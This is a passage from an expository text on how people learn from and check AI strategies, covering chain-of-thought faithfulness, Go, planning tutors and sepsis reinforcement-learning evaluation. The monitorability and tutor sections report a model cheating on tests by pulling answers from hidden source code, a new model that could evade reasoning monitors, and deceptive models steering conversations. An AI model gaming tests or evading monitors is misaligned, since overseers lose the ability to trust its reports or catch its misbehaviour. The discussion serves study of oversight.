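QUEEN's explanation of a move may not reflect how it chose that move. It might copy Leela's preferred move and then make up a reason. The researchers tested this on 1,000 positions that each had at least five moves of nearly equal value. QUEEN chose a different move from Leela's in 53.8% of them, which makes simple copying unlikely. But QUEEN could still settle on a move in its activations before it writes the analysis. Researchers could test this by stopping QUEEN halfway through an explanation, inserting a false claim that its intended move loses the queen, and letting it finish. If it still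 recommended that move, the written analysis would have had little effect on the choice.

### Reading a model's reasoning

The same question applies to the reasoning that chatbots now write before they answer, known as a chain of thought. This text is part of the model's calculation, not just a report of it, because each token becomes part of the input for the next one. Asked for 17 × 24, a model may first write that 17 × 20 is 340 and that 17 × 4 is 68. It can then use these two results to produce the answer, 408, instead of calculating everything at once.

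But the model also calculates in its activations, and not all of that appears in the text. For example, Claude could work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting. Training that rewards correct answers encourages a model to write what helps it reach them, but doesn't particularly encourage it to mention everything else that affected the answer.

Testers can find some omissions in a model's written reasoning by planting hints. Suppose they give a model 200 of Daphne's old cases twice, the second time with a note that the head of department favours surgery. The note changes the model's recommendation in 50 cases, and the written reasoning mentions it in 20 of those. In the other 30, someone reading the reasoning wouldn't know that the note had changed the recommendation. Shoppers who denied that position had influenced their choice of stockings made the same kind of omission, but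 nobody could rerun their decisions without that influence. The testers should run each version several times, since a model's answers can vary even when the case stays the same. The test also finds only the influences that someone has thought to plant.

Monitorability is a more modest goal than complete faithfulness. It requires the reasoning to contain enough for a person or program reading it to notice misbehaviour. For example, when GPT-5.6 Sol extracted an expected answer from hidden source code, a monitor could have caught it if the reasoning mentioned the plan, even if it left out much else.

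In September 2026, OpenAI reported that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was harder to monitor in this way. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, the company's documentation describes "a substantial decrease" from earlier models, with Astra scoring lower than GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths. *Astra Is Hard To Monitor* reports that OpenAI tested the model in ordinary conditions and in adversarial ones, where testers gave it an incentive to evade the monitor.

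OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* acknowledges that models of this class could evade the company's monitors in adversarial conditions, but notes that the evidence comes largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary, unrelated text, so evasion may mostly be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. It also found that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety and security restrictions overall. A model that is harder to read may still be safer if it misbehaves less, but that comparison depends on how well testers can detect violations without relying on the written reasoning.

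Future network designs may make a model's written reasoning harder to monitor. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes safety experts' alarm at Astra's use of looped transformers, which pass activations through the same layers more than once and so allow more calculation for each token the model writes. The experts feared that other companies would take the technique further, until people could no longer read the reasoning steps at all, though they weren't necessarily worried that it made Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the forecasting organization AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry-wide standard. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* points out that several OpenAI researchers had co-written a 2025 paper that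 called this kind of monitoring valuable but "fragile".

For now, written reasoning is worth reading because a bad reason in it gives Daphne grounds to question the advice. Even if she finds none, she still needs the program's record on similar patients.

### A model as a tutor

Daphne can also ask questions. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding conversation to the existing methods for understanding language models. In "agentic interpretability", the model works out what the user knows and misunderstands, and uses this to help the user understand the model better. It takes the initiative, as a good teacher does, instead of only answering questions. The paper contrasts this with "inspective" methods, such as probes, which researchers use to examine a network without its cooperation.

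The main attraction is that a model might teach people ideas that no person has had. Kim and colleagues imagine a version of AlphaZero that can talk. It might discover that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positional play, and then choose puzzles that the player can't yet solve alone but could solve with guidance. The psychologist Lev Vygotsky called this range the zone of proximal development. The player could ask questions, and the two could use an invented word for a concept that has no name. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's concepts had only positions and moves to learn from.

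The paper reports no experiment, but it describes how researchers could test its proposal. After the conversation, the learner sees new positions and predicts whether the concept applies to each, and the researchers compare these predictions with the system's own answers. If they can't get the system's answers, they can check whether the learner's results improve, for example whether a chess player's rating rises. Either test would measure learning more directly than the three chess studies did, but would be expensive and hard to repeat, because every learner has a different conversation.

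A friendly tutor may still be wrong about why it recommends a move. Kim and colleagues say that "Models do not know why they behave as they do", and hope that a person and a model can work it out together. This could go wrong if the tutor had the weakness that QUEEN shows. It would recommend strong moves but explain them with the wrong ideas, and a student who remembered those ideas would apply them in positions where they don't work. Tests on new positions should therefore include some where the tutor's stated idea leads to a different move from the one the system chooses.

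Kim and colleagues also admit their approach is poorly suited to models that might be deceptive. A conversation covers only part of what a model does, so it can miss important behaviour, and a deceptive model could steer the conversation. What the model has learned about the gaps in the user's knowledge would help it mislead the user as well as teach them. For high-stakes safety work, they recommend inspective methods instead. They wrote in 2025 that most advanced models didn't consistently show severe, overt deception, and saw this as an opportunity to learn from the models while that remained true. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating on METR's tests is a reason to check a model's cooperation before relying on it, although cheating on tests isn't the same as lying to a student.

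They suggest combining the approaches in what they call "open-model surgery". Researchers would change a model's activations while talking to it, and compare its explanations with the effects of the change. In the invented example of Willa's money, they could replace "fairness" with "peace" in the model's activations and ask why its advice changed. If it still said that it was being fair, they would have good reason to distrust its explanation. If it mentioned keeping the peace, its explanation would have passed one test, but only for a consideration the researchers had already found. They would know less about any they hadn't found, and Willa might prefer to hear a second model argue against the first before she decided.

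## Whether people learn machine strategies and keep them

The experiments with flowcharts and chess descriptions left open whether people would remember a machine's strategy, or teach it to others, once they no longer had access to the machine and its explanations.

### Five generations of players

Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, tested this with 1,155 people and a game in which early losses pay off later. The player makes ten moves through a network of 12 points. Each link is worth −50, 0, 100, 200 or 400 points, and the player sees where the links lead only on reaching the point they start from. Someone who always takes the best link on offer can earn 200 points ten times, or 2,000 in all. The 400-point links lie beyond at least three losses. A player who accepts those losses first can earn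 up to

3 × (−50) + 7 × 400 = 2,650.

People tend to avoid losses, so the researchers expected few of them to discover this strategy. A program using reinforcement learning first settled on the greedy strategy, then found this one. It took about five minutes and 20,000 rounds in total, while people practised on six networks.

The researchers set up 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In 15 of them, three first-generation players were trained programs, and all the other players in the experiment were human. From the second generation on, each player saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation and chose one to learn from, without knowing which were machines. The learner watched that player solve four networks, repeated the moves, and tried each network alone. The learner then solved four new networks for the next generation to watch.

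In the human-only populations, one person out of 600 discovered the strategy, and four others learned it from that person. In nine of the 15 mixed populations, people used it in every generation after the machines, and in the other six it died out. In the first generation of learners, 90% chose to learn from a machine. Nobody in the last generation had seen a machine play, but people in the mixed populations still earned an average of 229 points more per network than people in the human-only ones (95% confidence interval 72 to 407).

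A population could count as keeping the strategy even if most of its members never learned it, because the researchers classified populations by their best players' scores. People's written descriptions are better evidence that they understood the strategy. In each generation of learners in the mixed populations, about 30 to 50% described accepting losses on purpose. Learners never saw these descriptions, so they had to work out the idea from the moves. They also couldn't succeed by copying the moves, because every network was new to them.

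### Three conditions

Brinkmann and colleagues propose that a machine can permanently change how people solve a problem if its strategy meets three conditions. The strategy has to be hard for people to discover on their own, easy enough to learn and pass on, and visibly better, so that learners know whom to copy.

They explored these conditions with simulated players, each of whom used a random strategy (600 points on average), a greedy one (1,400) or the best one (2,200). They varied the chance of discovering the best strategy on an exploratory try and the chance of copying it successfully. Machines were 1,000 times as likely as people to discover the best strategy.

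In the simulation, a human-only population makes about 56 exploratory tries over five generations. If a person has one chance in 10,000 of discovering the strategy on each try, the population has about a 0.6% chance of finding it in that time. Three machines, with one chance in ten on each try, have about a 60% chance of finding it in the first generation alone.

The machines made a lasting difference only if the strategy was hard for people to discover and moderately hard to copy. Learners also had to choose the best performer to learn from. If they chose at random, adding machines to the first generation gave no lasting benefit.

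The simulation doesn't show how many real machine strategies meet its conditions. The researchers' pilot experiments suggest that the range is narrow, because people discovered simple strategies without help and couldn't learn ones that required long, precise sequences of moves. The strategy in the final experiment, taking the losses first, fits in a sentence. A chess endgame that takes hundreds of exact moves to win would be too hard for people to learn.

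Many hard decisions don't meet the third condition. If the researchers had hidden the scores, learners would have had little reason to copy a player who began by losing points.

### What professional Go players learned

Go provides evidence over a much longer period. Professionals study with programs but play their matches without them, and databases record their moves.

Shin, Kim and Kim (2021), in *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence*, compared the effects of two events. After AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016, professionals could study the moves it had played. In October 2017, they gained access to Leela Zero, a free program that shows which moves it is considering, the chance of winning after each, and how it expects play to continue. The researchers examined 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals and calculated for each one

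Δ = *V*(position after the program's move) − *V*(position after the player's move),

where *V* is Leela Zero's estimate of the player's chance of winning. The average gap was 3.52 percentage points. It hardly changed after AlphaGo's victory, but it shrank clearly after the release of Leela Zero. The improvement was limited to each player's first 50 moves.

South Korean players doing compulsory military service provided a comparison group. Men serve for 18 to 24 months, with little access to Go programs. While they were serving, their gap stayed roughly the same after Leela Zero appeared, which makes it less likely that professional play was improving anyway. But these players could also enter at most one tournament a month and had less time to study with others. Few professionals can have been serving at once, so the researchers might also have missed a moderate improvement.

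Shin and colleagues conclude that players learned from Leela Zero's reasoning and not just from its actions. "Reasoning" here means numbers and lines of play, since the program doesn't explain its moves in words. Players could also use it to analyze any position, including their own mistakes, whereas with AlphaGo they had only a fixed set of games. They may have benefited mainly from this extra feedback. Researchers could test this by giving some players the full version and others a version that shows only the best move in any position they enter.

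The larger study by Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, covers 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021, all from the first 60 moves of a game. It used KataGo to rate the moves and found that their quality changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016 and 2017. *AI Shapes Human Decision Making in Go* (Treacy, 2025) describes a separate analysis of nearly 750,000 moves, which also found that decisions improved.

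Players might have achieved this by memorizing what programs play. The 2023 study therefore looked for improvement in places where memorized moves would help less:

- Moves that differed from KataGo's choice, which made up about 60% of the total.
- Moves 21 to 50. By move 21, 99% of games had reached a sequence of moves that no earlier game in the database contained.
- Replies to an opponent who had just departed from KataGo's recommendations.

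Quality rose in all three. Players also began to depart from earlier games sooner, and this remained true when the researchers added 600,000 moves from games between programs to the earlier record.

These tests make it unlikely that players simply memorized whole openings, but they are worse at detecting memorization of smaller patterns. Go players use standard exchanges in each of the four corners. A player can follow a memorized exchange in the last corner after move 20, even though the whole-board position is new.

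Professionals adopted new corner patterns on a large scale. In *The dual edges of AI*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) studied the first eight moves in each corner in professional games from 2003 to 2021. The pattern that became the most popular had almost never appeared before players had strong programs, but soon accounted for 18.7% of corner openings. Memorizing such patterns probably explains part of the improvement, but it is less likely to explain all of it, because in the 2021 study players improved up to their own 50th move. That is about the 100th move of the game, usually well after the corner openings.

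Openings also became less varied as the new patterns spread. The four most common patterns had made up 8 to 13% of the total for about 15 years, and their share then rose to 37%. Choi and colleagues also added up the squares of all the patterns' shares, a standard measure of concentration. This sum rose from about 0.005 to 0.05, equivalent to going from 200 equally popular patterns to 20. The strongest players changed most. In 2021, the ten most common patterns accounted for 66.8% of openings by the top tenth of players and 52.6% by the bottom tenth. Choi and colleagues suggest that learning from programs takes expertise because programs don't explain their moves.

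Players became both more novel and less varied, which can happen when they abandon the old openings early but all choose the same new ones. This could be dangerous if the programs share a mistake, as they did with rings of stones. A study that uses a program to judge play would then record the players' new mistake as an improvement.

The 2023 study gives only limited support to its title's claim that novelty improved decisions. The researchers identified the first move in each game that made it differ from every earlier recorded game. Before superhuman programs, these new moves were about 0.61 percentage points worse than other moves, after adjustment for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards, new moves improved by 1.11 points and other moves by 0.60, which nearly closed the gap. Each game contains only one new move, so most of the total improvement must have come from other moves.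 Shin and colleagues leave open whether novelty caused any of the improvement.

### A tutor for planning

Go professionals can spend years learning from programs, but in *Leveraging artificial intelligence to improve people's planning strategies*, Callaway, Jain and colleagues (2022) tried to teach ordinary people a computed strategy in ten practice rounds. They used a version of the game from the flowchart experiments, with the biggest gains and losses at the last step. As in those experiments, the best strategy is to look at the end first.

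The researchers' tutor lets people plan for themselves and corrects each step. It calculates

loss(*b*,*c*) = max<sub>*c*′</sub> *Q*(*b*,*c*′) − *Q*(*b*,*c*),

where *b* is what the player knows so far and *Q*(*b*,*c*) is the expected result of looking at location *c* and then planning perfectly. After a poor choice, the tutor highlights the better ones and makes the player wait, with longer waits for worse mistakes. Someone who moves without looking anywhere waits 42 seconds. The researchers call this metacognitive feedback because it concerns how people decide. For comparison, other groups got feedback only on their first move, or practised without feedback.

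The table gives average scores in tests without feedback, where 0 is the result of choosing a path at random and 100 is the result of the best strategy or a close approximation.

| Test | Tutor | Feedback on moves | Practice only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same game | 94.4 | 73.5 | 77.0 |
| Flight planning with five steps | 74.6 | 57.0 | 57.5 |
| Flight planning, 24 hours after practice | 81.2 | 49.0 | 57.6 |
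| Game with equal stakes at every step, after practice with its own tutor | 77.2 | 63.0 | 59.0 |
| Road trip | 52.2 | 48.8 | 43.9 |

People could apply the strategy to a larger game and still used it a day later, the longest delay the researchers tested. The benefit was much smaller in the most realistic task, a road trip in which people looked up hotel prices and chose a cheap route to any city with an airport. Hotel prices varied most in those cities, so it again made sense to check the possible destinations first. Almost everyone who practised with the tutor had learned to start at the end in the spider game, but they did so on only 46% of road trips, compared with 39% for people who had only practised. The tutor's advantage over feedback on moves could easily have been due to chance.

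Before the road trip, the researchers asked people how the lesson from the spider game might help them plan one. Callaway and colleagues therefore think their estimate is probably an upper limit on how much would carry over to real life.

In a follow-up experiment, people kept using the strategy in a game where it had no particular advantage. They had learned the strategy but not when to use it. Johnson and colleagues describe judging when to use a strategy as one of the functions of metacognition. Callaway and colleagues think researchers should solve this problem before anyone uses such tutors in the real world.

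### "Server should cook twice"

A lesson can also be a single sentence. Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri (2021), in *Improving Human Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, looked for the most useful tip they could give to people managing a virtual kitchen. The player assigns chopping, cooking and plating to a chef, a sous-chef and a server, and tries to complete four burgers in as few time steps as possible. The method works as follows:

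1. Record people playing the game.
2. Use reinforcement learning to estimate *Q*(*s*,*a*), the best expected result after taking action *a* in situation *s*.
3. Take each possible tip of the form "in this situation, do that", and replace people's recorded actions wherever the tip applies.
4. Choose the tip that gives the highest total *Q*.

Like VIPER, which Osbert Bastani also helped develop, this method focuses on the mistakes that most worsen the outcome. The researchers compared it with a simpler method that tries to make people's actions match the best strategy as often as possible, regardless of how much each action matters. Another group received the tip that experienced players recommended most often, and a control group received no tip.

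In the harder version of the game, 1,011 people played two rounds with the full staff and four without the chef. The program's tip for the last four was "Server should cook twice". Without the chef, cooking holds everything else up, and the sous-chef can't do all of it quickly enough. The tip still seemed strange, because the server cooks very slowly and players had just learned to keep the server away from cooking. Experienced players recommended "Server should cook once", which gave the server some cooking but not enough. The simpler method's tip was "Sous-chef should plate twice".

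People who saw the program's tip finished the last round in 37.1 steps on average, when the minimum was 34. In this group, 19% played perfectly, compared with less than 1% in each of the other groups. The control group took four rounds to reach the level that people with the program's tip reached in the first. The tip about plating described part of the best strategy, but people who saw it were slower than people who saw no tip, probably because it drew their attention away from the cooking.

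Many people ignored the program's tip at first and more readily followed the experienced players' tip, which matched their intuitions. The share who followed the program's tip more than doubled over the four rounds. One participant tried it only after running into trouble and "came out ahead". Another did worse with it in two rounds and gave up. A good strategy can look bad to someone who hasn't yet learned the other steps it depends on. Those who persisted often worked out some of these steps themselves. People who received the program's tip were more likely than others to have the server chop once, another part of the best strategy, though nobody had told them to.

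Bastani and colleagues showed the tip in every round, so the experiment didn't test whether people remembered it. Players could also try strange advice four times in a few minutes and see a clear result each time. Daphne can't treat the same patient twice to see whether a puzzling recommendation works. If the kitchen players had chosen between the tips without seeing any results, many would presumably have picked the intuitive one, which was wrong.

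### Does relying on machines erode judgement?

In all these studies, people still made the decisions themselves. A hospital might instead let a program decide and ask Daphne only to approve. The philosophers Nir Eisikovits and Dan Feldman argue in *AI and Phronesis* (2022) that such arrangements will eventually weaken people's practical wisdom. They start from Aristotle's view that people develop good judgement through repeated practice. If machines take over ordinary judgements, people lose that practice, and their judgement could weaken even if the machines made no mistakes. In CommonWealth Beacon's *The promise and pitfalls of relying on artificial intelligence*, Eisikovits gives two examples of such judgements, deciding who should get a promotion and who should get a mortgage.

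Tsai and Ku, two philosophers in Taipei, find the argument convincing. They define practical wisdom as requiring people to know why they succeed at living well, and people wouldn't learn this just by approving good recommendations. The University of Bath's *AI could undermine managers' judgement unless used carefully* describes a similar concern about managers, who develop practical wisdom through first-hand experience.

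The argument depends on whether the judgements people give up would have prepared them for the ones they keep. People probably lose little wisdom by letting a program choose a film, but a manager who has never had to decide on a promotion may be less ready to settle a dispute between two employees. The planning tutor's weak effect on road trips suggests that practice at one kind of decision helps only a little with another. If so, handing over one kind of decision may do limited damage to the rest, but people would also find it hard to make up for the lost practice by doing something else.

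Yang replies in *Against Moral Deference* that AI systems designed to make moral judgements could help people develop practical wisdom, given the right accountability structure. Someone who has to answer for a decision has more reason to examine a machine's advice before accepting it. Go professionals use machines heavily and have become better at deciding without them. But their conditions are unusually favourable, because they have to play every match alone and a program can score each move they study.

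The planning tutor shows that a machine can also teach people how to make decisions, but it has to calculate the value of every step. A tutor could ask Willa whose interests she had overlooked, but it couldn't grade her answer by calculating a value.

Recent studies of generative AI suggest that how people use it matters. *Not all cognitive offloading is equal* distinguishes dependent use, in which people hand over the thinking, from autonomous use, in which they ask for other perspectives and evaluate the answers. In a sample of mainly students and people early in their careers, dependent use was associated with lower motivation, and metacognition didn't weaken the association. Low motivation may instead lead to dependent use, since people who aren't interested in a task have more reason to hand it over.

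*Negotiating epistemic authority in AI-assisted lesson planning* follows trainee mathematics teachers more closely. One accepted a complete lesson plan from an AI system although she was "not very sure that it was a good design". When she later reconstructed the plan, she did some of the reasoning she had skipped. Another trainee started with his own framework but later adopted an AI-generated activity without giving a reason. A few cases can show how people stop exercising judgement, but not how often. The second case suggests that starting with one's own framework only partly protects against this.

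*Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) tests feedback as a possible remedy for deskilling. After each exercise, learners receive feedback on how they used an AI assistant, what that meant for their practice, and something to notice. Other groups have unrestricted access to the assistant, earn fewer points when they ask for extensive help, or get both the feedback and the reduced points. According to the study's full title, the feedback reduces how much people offload to the assistant, but this is useful only if they also do better later without the assistant.

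Students and trainees are still developing their judgement, so studies of them can't show whether experienced doctors would lose theirs. Daphne's hospital could find out by having doctors decide a sample of cases each month before they see the program's recommendation. If their unaided decisions worsened over several years, while those of doctors at a similar hospital without the program didn't, that would be the loss Eisikovits and Feldman predict. The test would also give the doctors some of the practice the program had taken away, so doctors who use the program without such a test might lose more.

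## Checking a strategy by its results and its consistency

Even if nobody in Daphne's hospital can explain the program's strategy, staff can still compare patients' outcomes and look for contradictions in its answers. But they want to know whether the advice is good before anyone follows it, and at that stage they have only records of what doctors did.

Researchers have tried hard to learn from such records of sepsis treatment. Sepsis is an infection that leads to life-threatening organ failure. A patient's blood pressure often falls, and doctors try to raise it with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels. Both can do harm in the wrong dose, and doctors differ widely in how much they give and when.

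### The AI Clinician

In 2018, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, described a program that learned to choose these doses. They built it as follows:

1. Collect the records of 17,083 intensive-care admissions at a teaching hospital in Boston, and set a fifth aside for testing.
2. Divide each stay into four-hour steps, and describe the patient at each step by 48 variables, such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results.
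3. Group similar descriptions into 750 patient states.
4. Divide the doses of fluid and of vasopressor into five levels each, which gives 25 possible treatments.
5. Count how often each treatment in each state led to each other state, and ignore any change that occurred fewer than five times.
6. Use these counts to calculate the treatment in each state with the highest expected reward, where survival is worth +100 and death −100.

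They repeated this 500 times with different groupings of patients, picked the version with the best estimated results, and tested it on 79,073 admissions at 128 other hospitals. On average it recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors had given. It recommended vasopressors 30% of the time, while the doctors gave them 17% of the time. Komorowski and colleagues estimated the median value of the program's strategy at 84.5 and the doctors' at 56.9. They also found that the patients whose doses were closest to the program's recommendations were the least likely to die.

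The estimate of 84.5 looks too good when converted into deaths. If a fraction *m* of patients die, the average reward before discounting is 100(1 − *m*) − 100*m*, so 84.5 corresponds to a death rate of about 8%, but 16.4% of these patients died in hospital. The program discounts rewards by 1% for each step of delay, which makes the gap larger. If stays last about 14 steps, as they did in Boston, the doctors' death rate gives a value of about 58, close to the published figure. A value of 84.5 would then require a death rate of only 1–2%, and better doses of fluid and vasopressor seem unlikely to save nearly everyone.

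### Reweighting old decisions

Nobody had treated a patient by the program's strategy, so the researchers had to use off-policy evaluation, which estimates how one strategy would perform from records of decisions made under another. The usual method is importance sampling. It gives more weight to patients whose doctors happened to do what the new strategy would have done. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, explain it with sepsis as their example. (The group included three of the AI Clinician's developers.) For *N* patients, the estimated value is

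*V* = (1/*N*) Σ *w*<sub>*n*</sub>*R*<sub>*n*</sub>,

where *R*<sub>*n*</sub> is the reward for patient *n*. The weight *w*<sub>*n*</sub> multiplies together one ratio for each decision *t* during the patient's stay:

*w*<sub>*n*</sub> = ∏<sub>*t*</sub> *p*<sub>new</sub>(*a*<sub>*t*</sub>|*s*<sub>*t*</sub>) / *p*<sub>doctors</sub>(*a*<sub>*t*</sub>|*s*<sub>*t*</sub>).

Each ratio is the probability that the new strategy would choose the treatment the patient received, divided by the probability that doctors would choose it.

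Suppose there is only one decision, and doctors toss a coin to decide which of 200 similar patients get a drug. Of the 100 who get it, 90 survive, and of the 100 who don't, 70 survive. A new strategy would give the drug to 80% of such patients. Each treated patient then has a weight of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 and each untreated patient a weight of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, so the estimated survival rate is

(1.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 70) / 200 = 0.86.

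This is the right answer, since 80% of patients would have a 90% chance of survival and the rest a 70% chance.

The method works much less well when there are many decisions. Suppose the new strategy always recommends one particular treatment, and doctors chose it 10% of the time at each of five steps. If their choices were independent, the chance that a patient received the recommended treatment at every step would be 0.1<sup>5</sup>, or one in 100,000. A hospital with 100,000 records would find one such patient on average, and would have a 37% chance of finding none. If it found one, that patient's outcome would get a weight of 100,000. The table shows how quickly matching records become rarer as the number of steps grows. The average stay in the data that Gottesman and colleagues used was thirteen steps.

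| How often doctors chose the recommended treatment | Records that match for 5 steps | Records that match for 13 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of the time | 1 in 1.7 | 1 in 3.9 |
| 50% of the time | 1 in 32 | 1 in 8,192 |
| 10% of the time | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 trillion |

The further a strategy departs from what doctors do, the less we can learn about it from records of their decisions. Unfortunately, the strategies that depart furthest are also the most likely to include something doctors have missed.

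In real records, the number of patients whose treatment matches a strategy falls just as fast. When Gottesman and colleagues trained their own sepsis program and tested it on 3,855 patients, an average of only 25 had received the recommended treatment throughout. Those patients were also unusual, because their stays averaged only 3.7 steps. Even a strategy that always chose the doctors' most common treatment matched only 167 patients.

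Komorowski and colleagues made two adjustments to get more from their data. They divided by the total of the weights instead of by *N*, which makes the estimate less erratic but introduces some bias. They also evaluated a softened strategy that follows the program's recommendation 99% of the time and otherwise chooses among the other 24 treatments, so no patient's weight is exactly zero. But if the remaining 1% is shared equally, each of the other treatments has a probability of about 0.04%. If a patient received one that doctors choose 20% of the time, that single disagreement multiplies the patient's weight by about 0.002, so the patient hardly affects the estimate.

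### Why no treatment looked best

The AI Clinician's published results also included a strategy of never giving either drug, which appeared to do better than the doctors in most of the 500 versions. Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, asked how leaving septic patients untreated could be an improvement. In Gottesman and colleagues' data, one estimation method also ranked no treatment above every other strategy they tried.

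The no-drug strategy matches only patients who received no drugs, and doctors mostly withhold drugs from patients who are less ill. The weights could correct for this if the data included enough severely ill patients who received no drugs and the 750 states captured how ill each patient was. When either condition fails, the estimate describes what happens to healthier patients.

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019). They accepted this explanation of the no-drug result but denied that it applied to their program, which recommends more vasopressor than doctors give. They are right that the AI Clinician doesn't succeed by withholding treatment. But a program's recommendations can match the treatment of unusually healthy patients in other ways, for example by including the small dose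 that doctors give to people who are about to recover. To rule this out, researchers would have to check which patients had most of the weight and how ill they were. Gottesman and colleagues recommend always examining the weights.

Jeter and colleagues also argued that a program could "game the system" by recommending different treatments from the doctors' in the hardest cases. The deaths in those cases would count against the doctors but have almost no weight in the program's score. The AI Clinician couldn't have learned to do this directly, because its training didn't use the weighted estimate. But its developers used that estimate to pick one version out of 500, which favours versions that the estimate overrates. Testing the chosen version on records from other hospitals protects against choosing a version that scored well by luck, but not against a bias that affects both sets of records.

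To see what such a program would recommend, Jeter and colleagues built their own version with hourly steps, using 5,366 patients who had all received both drugs. It too had a high estimated value. Yet one patient's blood pressure stayed below the recommended minimum for much of a 15-hour period while the program advised no treatment. Komorowski and colleagues fairly objected that one hand-picked patient and a different program trained on different people couldn't show how their own program behaved. But the example does show that a program can have a high estimated value and still give alarming advice. Gottesman and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their own program, which tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all of those patients had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so the program recommended something doctors had hardly ever tried.

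Komorowski and colleagues had tried to prevent this by excluding rare treatments. They report that in 513 of the 750 states, doctors had chosen the recommended treatment more than 5% of the time. Excluding rare treatments limits how strange the advice can be, but it doesn't make the strategy easy to evaluate. If doctors chose the recommended treatment 5% of the time at each of five steps, only one record in 3.2 million would match the strategy at all five.

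The finding that patients did best when their doses matched the program's is also weaker evidence than it seems. Gottesman and colleagues drew the same kind of graph for their own program, for random doses and for no treatment. All three graphs showed the fewest deaths where the actual dose matched the recommended one. Sicker patients get larger doses, so patients who received far more than a low recommended dose were mostly those already likely to die. Komorowski and colleagues point out another flaw in their own graph. It used each patient's average difference from the recommended dose, so a patient who got a litre of fluid too much and later a litre too little counted as a perfect match.

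They never claimed the program was ready to use. In their reply, they describe it as a proof of concept that is "nowhere near ready" to recommend doses directly to patients and would first need testing in clinical trials.

### What doctors saw and the computer didn't

Importance sampling also assumes that the recorded state includes everything that affected both the doctor's choice and the patient's outcome. A factor that affects both but is not recorded is called a hidden confounder.

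Suppose a drug reduces the death rate from 50% to 40% in severe cases and from 10% to 8% in mild ones. A hospital has 1,000 patients of each kind. Doctors can tell the two apart at the bedside and give the drug to 900 of the severe cases and 100 of the mild ones.

| | Received the drug | Deaths | No drug | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe cases | 900 | 360 | 100 | 50 |
| Mild cases | 100 | 8 | 900 | 90 |
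| All patients | 1,000 | 368 | 1,000 | 140 |

The drug helps both groups, but 36.8% of the patients who received it died, compared with 14% of the others. Anyone who can see the first two rows can avoid the mistake of concluding that the drug is harmful. If nobody recorded how severe each case was, only the last row is available, and a program that learned from it would stop giving the drug. Ten times as many records would make the estimated death rates more precise but would not correct the mistake.

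*Trajectory Inspection* (2020) describes a known problem in sepsis research, where the methods researchers use to justify a learned strategy have also given high scores to a strategy of never treating anyone. Statistics alone can't establish that the records include every confounder, so Gottesman and colleagues advise researchers to ask doctors what they consider when choosing a treatment.

A program can also lose information that the hospital did record. Jeter and colleagues give the example of a patient whose blood pressure collapses, and who gets a vasopressor and recovers, all within four hours. The AI Clinician's summary of that step could show a normal average blood pressure and a dose of vasopressor. From many such steps, a program might learn to give vasopressors to patients with normal blood pressure.

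### When to start vasopressin

Doctors usually treat septic shock, the most dangerous form of sepsis, with the vasopressor norepinephrine, and they may add a second one, vasopressin. In a more recent and narrower study, *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS), Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to decide when to add vasopressin. They trained the program on data from 3,608 patients at five California hospitals and tested it mainly on data from 10,217 patients at 227 other hospitals.

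The program makes one yes-or-no decision each hour, whereas the AI Clinician chooses among 25 treatments. The program's reward combines survival with blood pressure, organ function, blood lactate and norepinephrine dose. Researchers disagree about such rewards. Jeter and colleagues criticized the AI Clinician for ignoring blood pressure, and Komorowski and colleagues replied that treatments which improve such measurements sometimes reduce long-term survival. Part of the reward in OVISS may also be too easy to earn, since a patient who gets a second vasopressor will often need less norepinephrine. However, the estimated improvement was about as large for survival alone, so the other measurements can't account for all of it.

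The learned rule would have given vasopressin to 87% of the test patients, whereas doctors gave it to 31%. The rule would also have started it earlier, at a median norepinephrine dose of 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute instead of 0.37. After adjustment for recorded differences between patients, those whose treatment agreed with the rule had 19% lower odds of dying in hospital (odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91).

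The rule differs greatly from what doctors did, even though it makes only one kind of decision. It would have given vasopressin to at least 5,698 patients who never received it, more than half of the total. Among patients for whom both the rule and the doctors started vasopressin, the two chose the same hour for only 14%.

Kalimouttou and colleagues calculated how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to explain the result away. This number is called the E-value. For a risk ratio *r* above 1, it is

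*E* = *r* + √(*r*(*r* − 1)).

When deaths are common, the square root of the odds ratio is a reasonable approximation to the risk ratio. Here that is √0.81 = 0.9. Its reciprocal is *r* = 1/0.9 = 1.11, which gives *E* = 1.46, the reported figure. An unrecorded problem that made patients 46% more likely to die and 46% more likely to get treatment that differed from the rule could produce the whole apparent benefit. A weaker confounder, with both figures at about 27%, could bring the upper end of the confidence interval to 1.

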